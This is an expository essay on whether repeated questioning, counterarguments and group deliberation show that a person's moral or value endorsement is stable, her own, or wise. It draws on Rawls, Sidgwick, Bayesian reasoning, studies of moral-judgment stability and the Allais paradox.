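# Time Delay, Counterarguments and Deliberation as Tests of Value Endorsements

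## What a test of an endorsement has to show

A value endorsement is a person's statement that a value is right, or wiser than another, for a given situation. Survey researchers, moral psychologists and philosophers collect such statements, and more recently so have people who write norms for AI systems. Usually a person answers once, within a few minutes, and the researcher combines the answer with everyone else's. Some researchers also ask the question again after a delay, present a counterargument, or bring people together to discuss it, on the theory that an answer that holds up is better evidence of wisdom than a first answer alone. Philosophers held versions of this theory long before anyone tested it experimentally.

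*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports a trial of a procedure called moral graph elicitation with 500 Americans, who took a median of fifteen minutes to complete it. A participant might chat with a language model about what an AI assistant should consider when someone asks it for advice on abortion. She then reads three stories, each about a fictional person who used to choose by one value and now chooses by another, and answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether that person became wiser. Suppose she answers "yes" for one of them.

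Her yes is a first reaction, given when the question first comes up, before any delay, objection or discussion. It adds one vote to the tally of participants' answers. Whether it counts as more than that depends on how she reached it or what happens to it later.

After endorsing a value, a person might rethink her judgment on her own, which is reflection. She might take part in deliberation, an exchange of reasons in a group, usually with balanced information and a moderator. A researcher might ask her again a month later to check for stability, meaning how often the same person gives the same answer to the same question at different times. If she changes her answer in a group, the cause may be conformity instead of the arguments. Conformity is moving toward what others think because they think it, not because of their reasons.

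### Which judgments deserve weight

The best-known conditions on how a person should reach a moral judgment come from the political philosopher John Rawls. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls sought a reasonable method of deciding between competing interests. He compared the task to inductive logic, the search for principles for judging how far evidence supports a claim. He planned to collect trustworthy moral judgments first and then find principles that would reproduce them.

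Rawls began by defining a competent moral judge. She has at least ordinary intelligence, knows the facts of the case, looks for reasons on both sides, stays willing to reconsider and tries to allow for her own prejudices. She can also imagine having each of the interests at stake and weigh it as if it were hers. Rawls did not require her to accept any particular principle, because he wanted to cite the agreement of competent judges as a reason for accepting a principle. If accepting the principle were what made them competent, the argument would be circular.

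A competent judge's verdict is a considered judgment, for the Rawls of 1951, if it meets seven conditions:

1. She is safe from the foreseeable consequences of the verdict. Nobody will punish her for deciding one way or the other.
2. She does not stand to gain personally from it.
3. The case involves an actual conflict of interests. Rawls excludes hypothetical cases, and he prefers ordinary ones that are not especially hard, because people have had a chance to reflect on those.
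4. A careful inquiry into the facts has come first, and everyone concerned has had a fair opportunity to state their side.
5. She feels certain. Rawls names this feeling "certitude", to keep it apart from certainty, which is a logical relation between a proposition and its evidence.
6. The judgment is stable: at other times and places, competent judges have decided similar cases the same way.
7. She has not reached it by consciously applying an ethical principle. She may think for as long as she likes, but a verdict that she derived from a principle would agree with that principle automatically, and so could not test it.

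The woman in the online study easily meets the first two conditions and probably meets the last. She fails the third because the person in the story is fictional. She fails the fourth because she has made no inquiry and has heard only a story that a language model wrote to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Nobody yet knows whether she meets the sixth.

A retest would check only part of what Rawls meant by "stable", because he wanted agreement across the whole class of competent judges as well as across time. Judgments fail his condition if judges decide a type of case one way one day and another way the next. They fail it equally if a third of the judges go one way, a third go the other and the rest do not know. His reason was that it seems unreasonable to have confidence in a judgment on which competent people disagree. That supports requiring agreement much better than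 it supports requiring constancy over time, which is what a retest measures.

A judgment that met all seven conditions could still be revised. People often blame someone for traits that person could not have chosen to be without. Rawls observed that when somebody points out the conflict with the rule that no one deserves blame for such traits, the people doing the blaming frequently withdraw the blame and keep the rule. This two-way correction grew into the method he later named reflective equilibrium.

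Rawls later loosened his conditions for a considered judgment, as Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022) describe in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*. From *A Theory of Justice* (1971) onward, he no longer explicitly requires a competent judge. The person must want to reach a correct judgment, be calm, and face neither threat nor temptation. She must also either have some confidence in the judgment or be able to keep it constant over time, whereas Rawls had previously required constancy. Knight's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Reflective Equilibrium*, summarizes the later conditions as having the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide rightly. Today, "considered judgment" usually has a similar meaning, namely a moral judgment that a person makes calmly, with relevant information and without a personal stake.

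Meeting conditions like Rawls's gives a judgment only limited support. Rechnitzer and Schmidt distinguish a strong filter, which admits only judgments that have positive reasons behind them, from a weak filter, which removes obvious errors, and they class Rawls's later conditions as weak. The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath give the example of someone who calmly, disinterestedly and confidently judges that morality requires an occasional random killing. Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that such a judgment would be extremely unlikely to last through a full process of adjusting judgments and principles to each other, but they do not claim that the conditions alone would rule it out.

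A filter can also exclude judgments it should keep. Knight describes a person with far-right commitments who still feels some pull toward equality and liberty but has little confidence in it. A rule that admits only confident judgments would discard the ones that might have led him to better commitments.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had set a harder standard for a different purpose. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he asked when a moral proposition that seems self-evident can count as certain. Its terms must be clear and precise, and its self-evidence must hold up under careful reflection. It must also be consistent with the other propositions one accepts as self-evident, and it must not be disputed by anyone whom one has no more reason to suspect of error than oneself.

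When he held the maxims of ordinary morality to this standard, most of them fell short. People assent to the maxims almost universally while the wording is vague, but they stop agreeing once somebody makes a maxim precise enough to decide a case. So people will probably still endorse "honesty matters" after any delay or debate, because it commits them to very little. The questions in an informative test have to be specific enough that a sensible person could answer either way.

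### Stable, one's own, wise

If the woman comes back after a month and says yes again, her answer does not establish that she really holds the value or, as a separate matter, that the value is a good one.

A person's endorsement is stable if her answers stay the same, which a researcher can check by counting. Whether it is her own depends on how she came to hold it, a question philosophers discuss under the heading of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes the autonomous person, in the simplest terms, as one who governs herself, and whose guiding considerations and desires do not simply come from outside. The endorsement is wise if the value is the better one to act on in that situation, whoever endorses it and for whatever reason.

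An example from Sidgwick shows that an endorsement can be stable without having the other qualities a test should look for. Well-bred people of his day could see at a glance what was honourable or polite, as clearly as they saw what was right, and felt no need of a further reason. They found only on reflection that these judgments rested on the authority of their circle's customs. Such a man might give the same answer about duelling every year for thirty years.

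A person's endorsement can also change and still be their own. Someone deciding whether to move her father into a care home may go back and forth for weeks, and each of her answers is hers. The best tests of ownership check whether she could have examined how she came to hold a value, and whether she would disown it if she did. Proceduralist accounts of autonomy build on this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describe their conditions for authentic endorsement as rather stringent. The same notes allow that the values behind a life of pure obedience may be deeply problematic even when a person freely embraces that life. An endorsement can therefore fully pass a test of ownership and still be unwise.

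Conversely, children often hold good values that they have not examined. A boy of ten repeats his grandmother's advice never to settle a quarrel while angry. The advice is wise, but he has not thought about it and would drop it if his friends laughed.

Klingefjord and colleagues say that a person considers one value wiser than another in some context if, having learned to choose by the first, she no longer needs the second, because the first clarifies what mattered in the second or balances it with other concerns. This definition explains what the woman means by her yes, but a test would have to help establish whether she is right.

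### The inference in numbers

An endorsement survives a test if the person still gives it afterwards. Surviving is evidence of wisdom to the extent that wise endorsements survive more often than unwise ones do, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, turns this into arithmetic:

$$\frac{P(\text{wise} \mid \text{survives})}{P(\text{unwise} \mid \text{survives})} = \frac{P(\text{wise})}{P(\text{unwise})} \times \frac{P(\text{survives} \mid \text{wise})}{P(\text{survives} \mid \text{unwise})}$$

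The term on the left is the posterior odds of wisdom, the first term on the right is the prior odds, and the last is the likelihood ratio. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 60% is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5.

Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) apply the rule to a medical screening test. Half a percent of people have the condition, and the test detects 99% of them but also gives a false positive for 2% of everyone else. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 50. Even so, a person who tests positive has only about a 20% chance of having the condition, because the prior probability was so low. A month's delay or an afternoon's debate is unlikely to separate wise endorsements from unwise ones nearly as well as this test separates people with the condition from those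 without it.

In an invented example, 60% of the endorsements in a study are wise. If 90% of the wise endorsements and 45% of the unwise ones survive the test, the likelihood ratio is 2, the odds rise from 1.5 to 3, and a surviving endorsement has a 75% probability of being wise. If 80% of the unwise endorsements survive instead, the ratio drops to 1.125 and the probability is only about 63%. If dogmatic views survive best, so that 90% of the unwise endorsements survive but only 80% of the wise ones do, the probability is about 57%, which is below the initial 60%, so standing firm is a reason to trust the person's endorsement slightly less.

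| Invented case (prior 60%) | Wise that survive | Unwise that survive | Likelihood ratio | Share of all that survive | Chance of wisdom if it survived | Chance that the original was wise if the person changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating test | 90% | 45% | 2.00 | 72% | 75% | 21% |
| Weak test | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 86% | 63% | 43% |
| Dogmatic views last best | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | 84% | 57% | 75% |

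Researchers can directly observe only the fifth column, overall survival, which is a poor guide to the others. The most informative of the three tests has the lowest overall survival, so a study that finds high stability may well have used an easy test. The second and third cases have similar overall survival, 86% and 84%, but surviving makes an endorsement more likely to be wise in the second case and less likely in the third, where an abandoned endorsement is more likely to have been wise than one that lasted.

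To learn how often wise and unwise endorsements each survive, someone has to sort a batch of endorsements into wise and unwise by some means other than whether they lasted. Defining "wise" as whatever survives reflection would make the test circular. No unwise endorsement could ever survive, so the likelihood ratio would be infinite and no result could count against the test. Rawls avoided the same circularity by not defining competent judges by their verdicts.

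It also matters whether the tests are independent. Two tests with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would multiply the odds by 4 and raise the probability that an endorsement is wise from 60% to about 86%, but only if passing the first does not change the chance of passing the second, both among wise endorsements and among unwise ones. If a woman passes both because she is stubborn, the second pass adds little evidence to the first.

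### Why the wrong endorsements last and the right ones change

An endorsement can persist for many reasons unrelated to its merits, the simplest being memory. If half of the participants in the discriminating test recall which box they ticked and tick it again, while the other half behave as before, survival rises to 95% for wise endorsements and 72.5% for unwise ones. The ratio falls from 2 to about 1.3, and the probability that a surviving endorsement is wise falls from 75% to about 66%. Because memory raises survival for both kinds, it improves the study's stability figure while moving the ratio closer to 1.

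The wish to be consistent has a similar effect, which is probably stronger when the person gave her first answer in front of somebody. Changing the answer means admitting that she was wrong or had not thought about it. A counterargument can add to the pressure, because giving way to it also means losing an argument.

Group identity is more worrying. Some values mark a person as a member of a church, a party or a profession, and she can lose friends by giving one up. If unwise values mark membership more often than wise ones do, the ratio can fall below 1, as in the third case. Rawls's first condition is meant to exclude such cases, because a woman whose congregation will hear her answer is not safe from its consequences. An anonymous questionnaire keeps her answer from the congregation, but going against the group may still feel to her like betraying it.

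Familiarity can also make an opinion seem self-evident when it is not. Sidgwick warned of this, and warned that people tend to mistake any strong sentiment for an intuition. He thought attentive reflection at least partly dispels the illusion. A delay without reflection does not, and it may strengthen the illusion if the person keeps hearing the opinion in the meantime.

A person can also abandon a wise endorsement for no good reason. Some of this is noise, as when she misreads the question, is tired, or was nearly undecided and answers the other way. If one in five answers in the second round of the discriminating test were a coin flip, 82% of wise endorsements and 46% of unwise ones would survive. The chance that a surviving endorsement was wise would fall only from 75% to about 73%. The chance that a dropped endorsement was wise would rise more, from 21% to 33%, so it would be a mistake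 to discard it as confidently.

Persuasion is different because it pushes people in a particular direction. A skilled speaker with a poor case can talk people out of a good value. If all the speakers in a study argue for the same side, the share of endorsements that survive reflects the choice of speakers as much as the wisdom of the values. Balanced materials are supposed to guard against this.

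Social pressure is the hardest to judge from outside, because giving way to other people is sometimes the right response. Under Sidgwick's fourth condition, a person should move to something like neutrality when she learns that someone no more likely to be mistaken than she is disagrees with her, even before she hears that person's reasons. So a woman who wavers when four sensible people in her group disagree with her may be conforming, or she may be treating their disagreement as evidence, and a survey will record the same change of answer in either case. The strength of that evidence depends largely on how the four formed their view. If three of them simply went along with the first, she has treated one person's disagreement as if it were four people's.

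## Asking the same question again after a delay

The simplest test is to wait and ask again. A month later, the woman in the online study reads the same three stories and answers a second time, without having heard counterarguments or joined a group discussion in between. Psychologists call this a test-retest design and mostly use it to check questionnaires. If a scale measures something lasting about a person, their score should not change much in a few weeks.

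The researcher puts some questions to a group of people, waits a fixed time, puts the same questions to those who come back, and compares each person's two answers. The hard part is getting a fresh judgment the second time instead of a memory of the first. So researchers change the names in a story, shuffle the order, or hide one repeated question among fifty new ones. They also lose people along the way. If the careless ones drop out first, those who remain will look steadier than the group they came from. (Some retests follow a treatment, such as a conversation with a chatbot two weeks earlier or a deliberation event a year earlier, and these measure whether the treatment's effect lasted.)

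Psychologists usually report the result as a correlation, *r*, which is 1 when people's second answers line up perfectly with their first and 0 when the two are unrelated. By convention, they call 0.70 adequate. The correlation is a poor guide to how many people changed sides because it ignores any movement that everyone shares. If every participant moved two points toward "no" on a seven-point scale, it would still be 1. Counting the changed answers is better, but that also requires some care.

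### Telling noise from changed views

Suppose every participant holds a fixed view on a yes-or-no question, but each answer has a 10% chance of failing to match that view because the participant misreads, hurries or clicks the wrong box. A participant's two answers differ when exactly one of them is a mistake, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. This rate doesn't depend on the delay, so a researcher would find that 18% of people gave a different answer whether she asked again after an hour or after ten years. She could then wrongly report that nearly a fifth of people had changed their minds.

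Now suppose that some people really do switch between the two occasions. If *e* is the chance that an answer departs from the view behind it, and *c* is the share of people who have switched, then the share whose two answers differ is

$$D = 2e(1-e) + c\,(1-2e)^2$$

With *e* at 10%, that comes to 18% plus 0.64 times *c*. If 5% of people have switched, 21% of the pairs differ, and if a quarter have switched, 34% do. The 18% stays the same however long the gap is, but *c* can grow with a longer gap. So the researcher needs at least two gaps, ideally with one too short for anyone to have changed their mind. The disagreement at the short gap estimates the noise, and any additional disagreement at the longer gap points to changed views.

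The excess could also come from forgetting. If half the participants remember their first answer after an hour and repeat it, only 9% of the pairs differ. If nobody remembers after a month, 18% differ, even though no one's views have changed. A flat rate is therefore good evidence against lasting change, but a rising rate is weaker evidence for it, especially if the researcher disguised the repeated questions poorly.

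A third round of questions gives a separate check on whether changed answers are noise. Under pure noise, a person whose first two answers differ has an even chance of changing again, because the error is equally likely to be in either answer. A person whose first two answers match has an 11% chance of changing in the third round if *e* is 10%. Someone who had changed her view permanently would be no more likely than anyone else to change again.

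### Three weeks of sacrificial dilemmas

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) reports a study with three such rounds, 6 to 8 days apart. It used six sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which someone can let one person die to save five. In one, a man on a pier can make noises that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and toward a single swimmer. Participants rated whether he should do it on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", with "Neither" in the middle. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between the first two rounds to make the stories harder to recognise. They analysed 288 people for the first two rounds, nearly all of them British, and 241 for the third.

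Between the first round and the second, 49% of the ratings changed. Just under half of these changes were of degree, on the same side of the scale. Only 14% of all the ratings crossed the midpoint, from saying the man should do it to saying he should not, or the reverse. Another 11% moved onto or off "Neither". Moral judgment therefore looks 51% stable if any change counts, but 86% stable if only crossings count. Crossings matter most for a yes-or-no endorsement, and they averaged 3.6 points, about half the scale.

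Ratings crossed the midpoint least often (8%) for a surgeon who could kill a patient to use his organs, and most often (20%) for a visitor to a chemical plant who could redirect poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. Of the participants, 46% never crossed the midpoint on any dilemma, and another third did so on exactly one, so the crossings were spread across many people rather than concentrated in a few who answered at random.

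There is little support for the idea that people changed their answers because dilemmas are built to be hard. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren 2020), a master's thesis from the same project, predicted that judgments about dilemmas would be less stable than answers to two questionnaires that ask about moral matters in general terms, but all three proved about equally stable. The published paper reports a correlation of 0.66 for the dilemmas, compared with 0.44 to 0.82 for other moral questionnaires. This comparison is rough, because the other studies used different scales and often longer delays. It is still the closest this literature comes to retesting values rather than verdicts on cases, since the questionnaires include general statements about matters such as fairness and loyalty. It gives no sign that people hold much more firmly to those general statements.

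The second explanation was that people had become surer of their views by the second week and so gave more extreme ratings. Growing confidence cannot move a rating across the midpoint, but it could explain changes that stayed on one side. However, only 45% of those changes were toward the extreme, about what would be expected by chance.

The third was that people had thought again and found reasons to change, which is what anyone hoping to learn about wisdom from a delay would want. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this in three ways. They gave participants questionnaires and puzzles meant to measure open-mindedness, enjoyment of hard thinking and the habit of checking a first hunch, and the scores barely predicted who changed. They also asked participants directly whether thought or discussion had changed their mind about at least one dilemma, and 16% said it had. Those participants accounted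 for about a sixth of the changed ratings and just under a fifth of the midpoint crossings. Finally, they looked at whether changes lasted. People who had crossed the midpoint between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of crossing again between the second and third, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that the changes generally did not persist.

Five times the odds of something uncommon can still be well short of likely. About 12% of all ratings crossed in the second interval, which, combined with the fivefold odds, implies that roughly one in three of those who had already crossed did so again. The share may be somewhat higher, since the statistical model had already allowed for some people and some dilemmas being less steady than others. One in two would be expected from pure noise alone. The figures therefore fit a large amount of noise, with room for a fair number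 of lasting changes. Comparing the first round with the third, two weeks apart, would have helped, but the published tables compare only neighbouring rounds.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong concede that their test of the reasons explanation has weaknesses, since people are poor at reporting why they changed their minds and one of the three scales had low internal consistency. They also leave open the possibility that something incidental, such as tiredness or mood, changed between rounds. This report can treat a passing mood as noise, because the answer it produces lasts only as long as the mood.

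### Who should get the kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), a second group that also included Sinnott-Armstrong, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Their paper, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, reports two small studies, of 19 and 52 people, who answered in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When nearly everyone agreed on the patient, individuals gave the same answer about 99% of the time. On the three comparisons that divided people in the larger study, they did so 86 to 88% of the time. Haste does not seem to explain the changes, because on those three comparisons people took longer when they departed from their usual choice (in one case, an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1).

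The study also estimated how much of the disagreement between sessions was noise. It fitted a statistical model to each participant's choices in each session and measured how often models from different sessions picked the same patient. Some disagreement is inevitable, because a model fitted to 60 choices is only an approximation. To estimate how much, the study simulated a chooser that always followed a fixed list of rules and fitted models to its answers to the same questions. These models agreed with each other about 88% of the time. Models of the same real participant agreed about 80% of the time, and models of different participants agreed 73 to 75% of the time. Participants were therefore less consistent than the simulated chooser, and their choices were only a little more like their own from a few days earlier than like a stranger's.

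Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They recruited 1,410 people, of whom 1,227 passed the attention checks, and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. The sessions were about two days apart, so all five took a little over a week. Each session had 60 comparisons between two patients, who differed in eight respects: dependent children, years of life to be gained, years on the waiting list, hours of work afterwards, drinking before the diagnosis, violent crimes, obesity, and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. The same six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients swapped left and right and the features in a new order.

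The six cases varied in how much had to be traded off. In one of the lopsided cases, Patient A would gain 15 years from the transplant and Patient B would gain 10, but B did better on all seven other features, including two children to A's none, seven years of waiting to A's one, and no crimes to A's two. In the hardest case, four features favoured one patient and four favoured the other.

Keswani and colleagues defined a participant's response stability on a repeated comparison as

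$$RS(S;i) = \frac{\text{number of times } i \text{ chose her more frequent answer to } S}{\text{number of times } i \text{ saw } S}$$

where *i* is the participant and *S* the comparison. (One sentence in the paper describes the fraction the other way round, as the share of answers that deviate; the formula is the one they use.) A woman who sees a comparison ten times and picks Patient A in eight of them scores 80%, and so does one who picks Patient B in eight. Response instability is the remainder, 20% in her case. Averaged over participants it ran from about 6% to 20%, depending on the comparison, and it was lowest on the two lopsided ones.

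Those percentages look small partly because of how the score is calculated. With two options, the more frequent answer always gets at least half of the choices, so stability cannot fall below 50%. Even someone who flipped a coin every time would score about 62% on average over ten showings and 66% over six, because one side usually comes up more often by chance. An instability of 20% is therefore more than halfway from perfect stability to coin-flipping.

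The 6 to 20% in the kidney study can't be compared directly with the 14% of ratings that crossed the midpoint in the dilemma study. The kidney figures measure how often people departed from their usual answer, while the 14% measures how often two answers landed on opposite sides. The woman with eight A's and two B's departed from her usual answer 20% of the time, but 16 of the 45 possible pairs of her answers differ, or 36%. The noise formula converts the dilemma study's 14% into a departure rate of about 8%, near the low end of the kidney range, so the two studies seem to agree fairly well.

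The comparisons on which people wavered were mostly the ones they found close. Keswani and colleagues estimated from each participant's other answers how much weight she gave to each feature, added up the weighted features to get a score for each patient, and called a comparison difficult to the extent that the two scores were close:

$$\text{difficulty}(A,B;i) = -\left|\sum_F \hat\beta_F^{(i)}\,(A_F - B_F)\right|$$

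Here the β's are her weights, and A_F and B_F are the two patients' values on feature *F*. Difficulty is 0 when she has no reason to prefer either patient and becomes more negative as the choice gets clearer. Stability fell as difficulty rose. It was also lower among people who used more of the features, and slightly lower among people who took longer to answer.

Keswani and colleagues seem to go too far in taking these links as a sign that instability is more than random noise. The links do rule out noise that affects every question equally, like a slipped finger. But a person with fixed weights who adds them up slightly differently each time will also waver on close calls and hardly ever on clear ones. The Bradley-Terry model, from which they derived the difficulty score, behaves this way, giving near-even odds when the scores are nearly equal. The uniform 10% in the worked example is a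 simplification for the same reason.

Their other measure is more useful for detecting changed views. Model stability compares the model fitted to a participant's choices in one session with the model fitted to her choices in another:

$$MS(j_1,j_2;i) = \mathbb{E}_T\left[\frac{p^{obs} - p^{exp}}{1 - p^{exp}}\right]$$

Here *j*₁ and *j*₂ are the two sessions, *p*ᵒᵇˢ is the share of a large random set *T* of comparisons on which the two models pick the same patient, and *p*ᵉˣᵖ is the share expected by chance. The full formula also has a vanishing term to handle division by zero. If the models agree on 80% of comparisons and chance would give 50%, model stability is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Model stability is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

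Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew. Noise alone does not produce this pattern, because every session had the same number of questions, so errors in fitting the models should be about as large after two days as after eight. But the correlation with the gap was only −0.12, so the gap accounted for a little over 1% of the variation in rank. Longer gaps also had more sessions in between, so the drift may have come from practice or boredom rather than time. Memory of earlier answers is less of a concern here, because most of the 60 comparisons in a session were new.

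Each repeated comparison appeared twice in every session, so disagreement within a session could have served as an estimate of noise, and any additional disagreement between sessions as a sign of change. This would have been a cleaner test than the stability score, which combines both kinds of repeat into one number.

Splitting the participants at the median on both measures gave 147 who were steady on both, 153 who were unsteady on both, and about 50 in each mixed group. Those who were steady on both started with simple rules and simplified them further, relying more each session on whichever feature mattered most to them. Those who were unsteady on both used many features and kept changing the weights they gave them.

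Keswani and colleagues study this because developers train AI systems on people's choices, usually collected once. They trained a small neural network on 80% of each participant's choices and tested it on the rest. It was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the least steady group than for the steadiest. The difference was 5 points for GPT-2, a language model, when it was trained on everyone's pooled choices, although it did worse than the small network for all four groups. These differences are not evidence that anyone's views changed, because a person who answers partly at random is harder to predict even if her views stay the same. The researchers also trained the small network on a single session and tested it on the later ones. For three of the four training sessions, its errors for the least steady group grew with the number of questions since training. This suggests modest drift,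 as does the falling model stability.

### Whether the later answer is the better one

A person's first and second answers may conflict, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that two incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. They compare the person to two equally competent people who disagree, since she has no more reason to trust today's answer than last week's unless something is known to have distorted one of them. Sidgwick advised moving toward neutrality in a disagreement between such people, and his advice seems just as apt for a disagreement with oneself.

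When the two answers differ only because of noise, asking a third time is a practical remedy. If each answer departs from her fixed view 10% of the time, the majority of three departs from it less than 3% of the time. The majority answer is a better estimate of what she thinks, but it doesn't show whether she is right.

When a person's view has really changed, the later answer deserves more weight only if the change came about in a good way, and the choices themselves rarely show whether it did. Keswani and colleagues discuss participants who came to rely on fewer features. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case an AI system should follow their earlier choices. Or they may have worked out over several sessions what they cared about, in which case it should follow the later ones. The data fit both explanations equally well, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that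 researchers must also ask people for their reasons.

A deeper limitation of a retest is that survival is evidence of wisdom only if people hold wise views more firmly than unwise ones. If they slip 10% of the time on both, 82% of each kind survive, the likelihood ratio is 1, and survival is no evidence of wisdom. The kidney studies suggest that people waver mostly on close calls, and how close a call seems depends on how much weight a person gives each consideration. A man who would never give a kidney to anyone with a criminal conviction has an easy choice whenever just one of the two patients has a record, and he will make the same choice every time. Someone who weighs the conviction against the patient's children and her nine years on the waiting list will sometimes choose one way and sometimes the other. The man would do better on a retest, though it is hard to believe that he is wiser.

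In both kidney studies, people tended to agree with one another on the comparisons that individuals answered consistently over time, so the two halves of Rawls's stability condition seem to go together. That is a reason to give a stable answer somewhat more weight, provided that the agreement does not come from a shared prejudice.

Unlike questions about values, questions of fact have known answers, which psychologists have used to test how much a second answer adds. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked for a second and different guess at each. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. A statistics exercise from McGraw Hill, modelled on a later replication, has the same result. Because the average also beat the second guess, the second guess was not simply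 a correction of the first, and each held some information that the other lacked.

Averaging reduces only the part of the error that varies from one guess to the next. In an invented example, people guess the year of a treaty. Each person's guesses centre on a year that is typically 30 years off, because she misunderstands something about the period, and her individual guesses scatter around that year by about 20 years. A single guess is then off by about 36 years (root mean square). Averaging two of her own guesses reduces this only to 33, because both contain the same misconception. Averaging her guess with another person's reduces it to about 25, if their misconceptions are unrelated. *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2014), a Slow Searching blog post on the experiment, likewise reports that averaging two answers from one person is not nearly as good as averaging answers from two people. A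 moral blind spot presumably works like the 30-year error, so the woman in the online study would still have hers at the second session.

Simply asking someone again may not help much, even when the question has a right answer. The psychologists Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig had people guess the dates of historical events twice. According to Boing Boing (2009), participants who simply gave a second estimate added little knowledge or diversity. Herzog and Hertwig told another group to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and guess again. The method was meant to make one person's guesses nearly as good as two people's, and the gain seems to have come from those instructions. The retests of moral judgment have all simply repeated the question. When the woman comes back, a researcher could easily ask her to suppose that her yes was a mistake and work out what she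 might have missed.

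## Putting counterarguments to one person

A researcher can also record the woman's yes, give her a reason it might be a mistake, and ask again, leaving her free to keep or change her answer. The reason can be an argument for the other side or a conflict between this answer and something else she has said.

The method works most cleanly on choices between gambles, where economists and psychologists have used it for decades. The rules of rational choice are exact, so a researcher can prove that two of a person's choices conflict, which nobody can do for values such as "be honest" and "be kind".

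### Savage and the Allais choice

In May 1952, over lunch at a symposium in Paris, the French economist Maurice Allais put two hypothetical choices to the American statistician Leonard Savage. Savage's answers violated an axiom of the theory of rational choice he had come to present. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, examine how he dealt with the conflict.

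The amounts vary between accounts. In a common version, the first choice is between $1 million for certain (gamble 1) and a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing (gamble 2). The second choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing (gamble 3), and a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing (gamble 4). Many people, like Savage, pick gamble 1 and then gamble 4.

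The conflict is easier to see if a draw from 100 numbered tickets settles each gamble.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble a person takes. On the other eleven tickets, gamble 3 is identical to gamble 1 and gamble 4 to gamble 2. The second pair is therefore the first pair without what Weber, in *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, calls a common consequence, the 89% chance of $1 million. Savage's sure-thing principle tells people to ignore an outcome they would get either way, so anyone who takes gamble 1 should take gamble 3. Expected utility theory, in which people weight the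 value *u* of each prize by its probability, gives the same result. Choosing gamble 1 over gamble 2 implies

$$0.11\,u(\$1\text{m}) > 0.10\,u(\$5\text{m}) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and choosing gamble 4 over gamble 3 implies the same inequality with the sign reversed. No set of values satisfies both.

Allais thought the common choice was reasonable, and there is a plausible case for it. A person who draws ticket 1 in gamble 2 has given up a million dollars she could have had for certain. In gamble 4 she would probably have won nothing anyway, so drawing the same ticket hurts less.

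Savage thought it over, switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3, and wrote that he had "corrected an error", although he still felt drawn to his first answers. But he could also have removed the conflict by keeping gamble 4 and switching from gamble 1 to gamble 2. Dietrich and colleagues illustrate the general point with someone who chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. She must change at least one of the three choices to make her preferences consistent, but an observer can't tell which without finding a fault in how she reached one of them.

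The economist Itzhak Gilboa, whom Dietrich and colleagues quote, calls a way of behaving rational for someone if she does not wish to change it when confronted with an analysis of it. This respects her judgment, but it is circular as a test, and it would count her as rational even if she kept her behavior only because she had not understood the analysis.

### Arguments against whichever answer a person gave

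In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. They used Allais's problem and one from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. In Ellsberg's problem, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". A yellow ball pays the same under both options in each pair, so this combination also violates the sure-thing principle.

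Slovic and Tversky asked people to choose, gave them a written argument for the answer they had rejected, and let them choose again. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports that few people changed their choices and that violating the principle remained the most common pattern. However, Slovic and Tversky had only 29 participants, who chose between imaginary prizes.

Economists at the University of Osnabrück have since repeated the Allais part with 147 people, each of whom played out one randomly selected choice for real money. People who had violated the principle read an argument for it, and people who had obeyed it read Allais's argument against it. Afterwards, 65 people (44%) switched, 33 from obeying to violating and 32 the other way. These switches nearly cancelled out, so the number who obeyed the principle fell only from 87 to 86.

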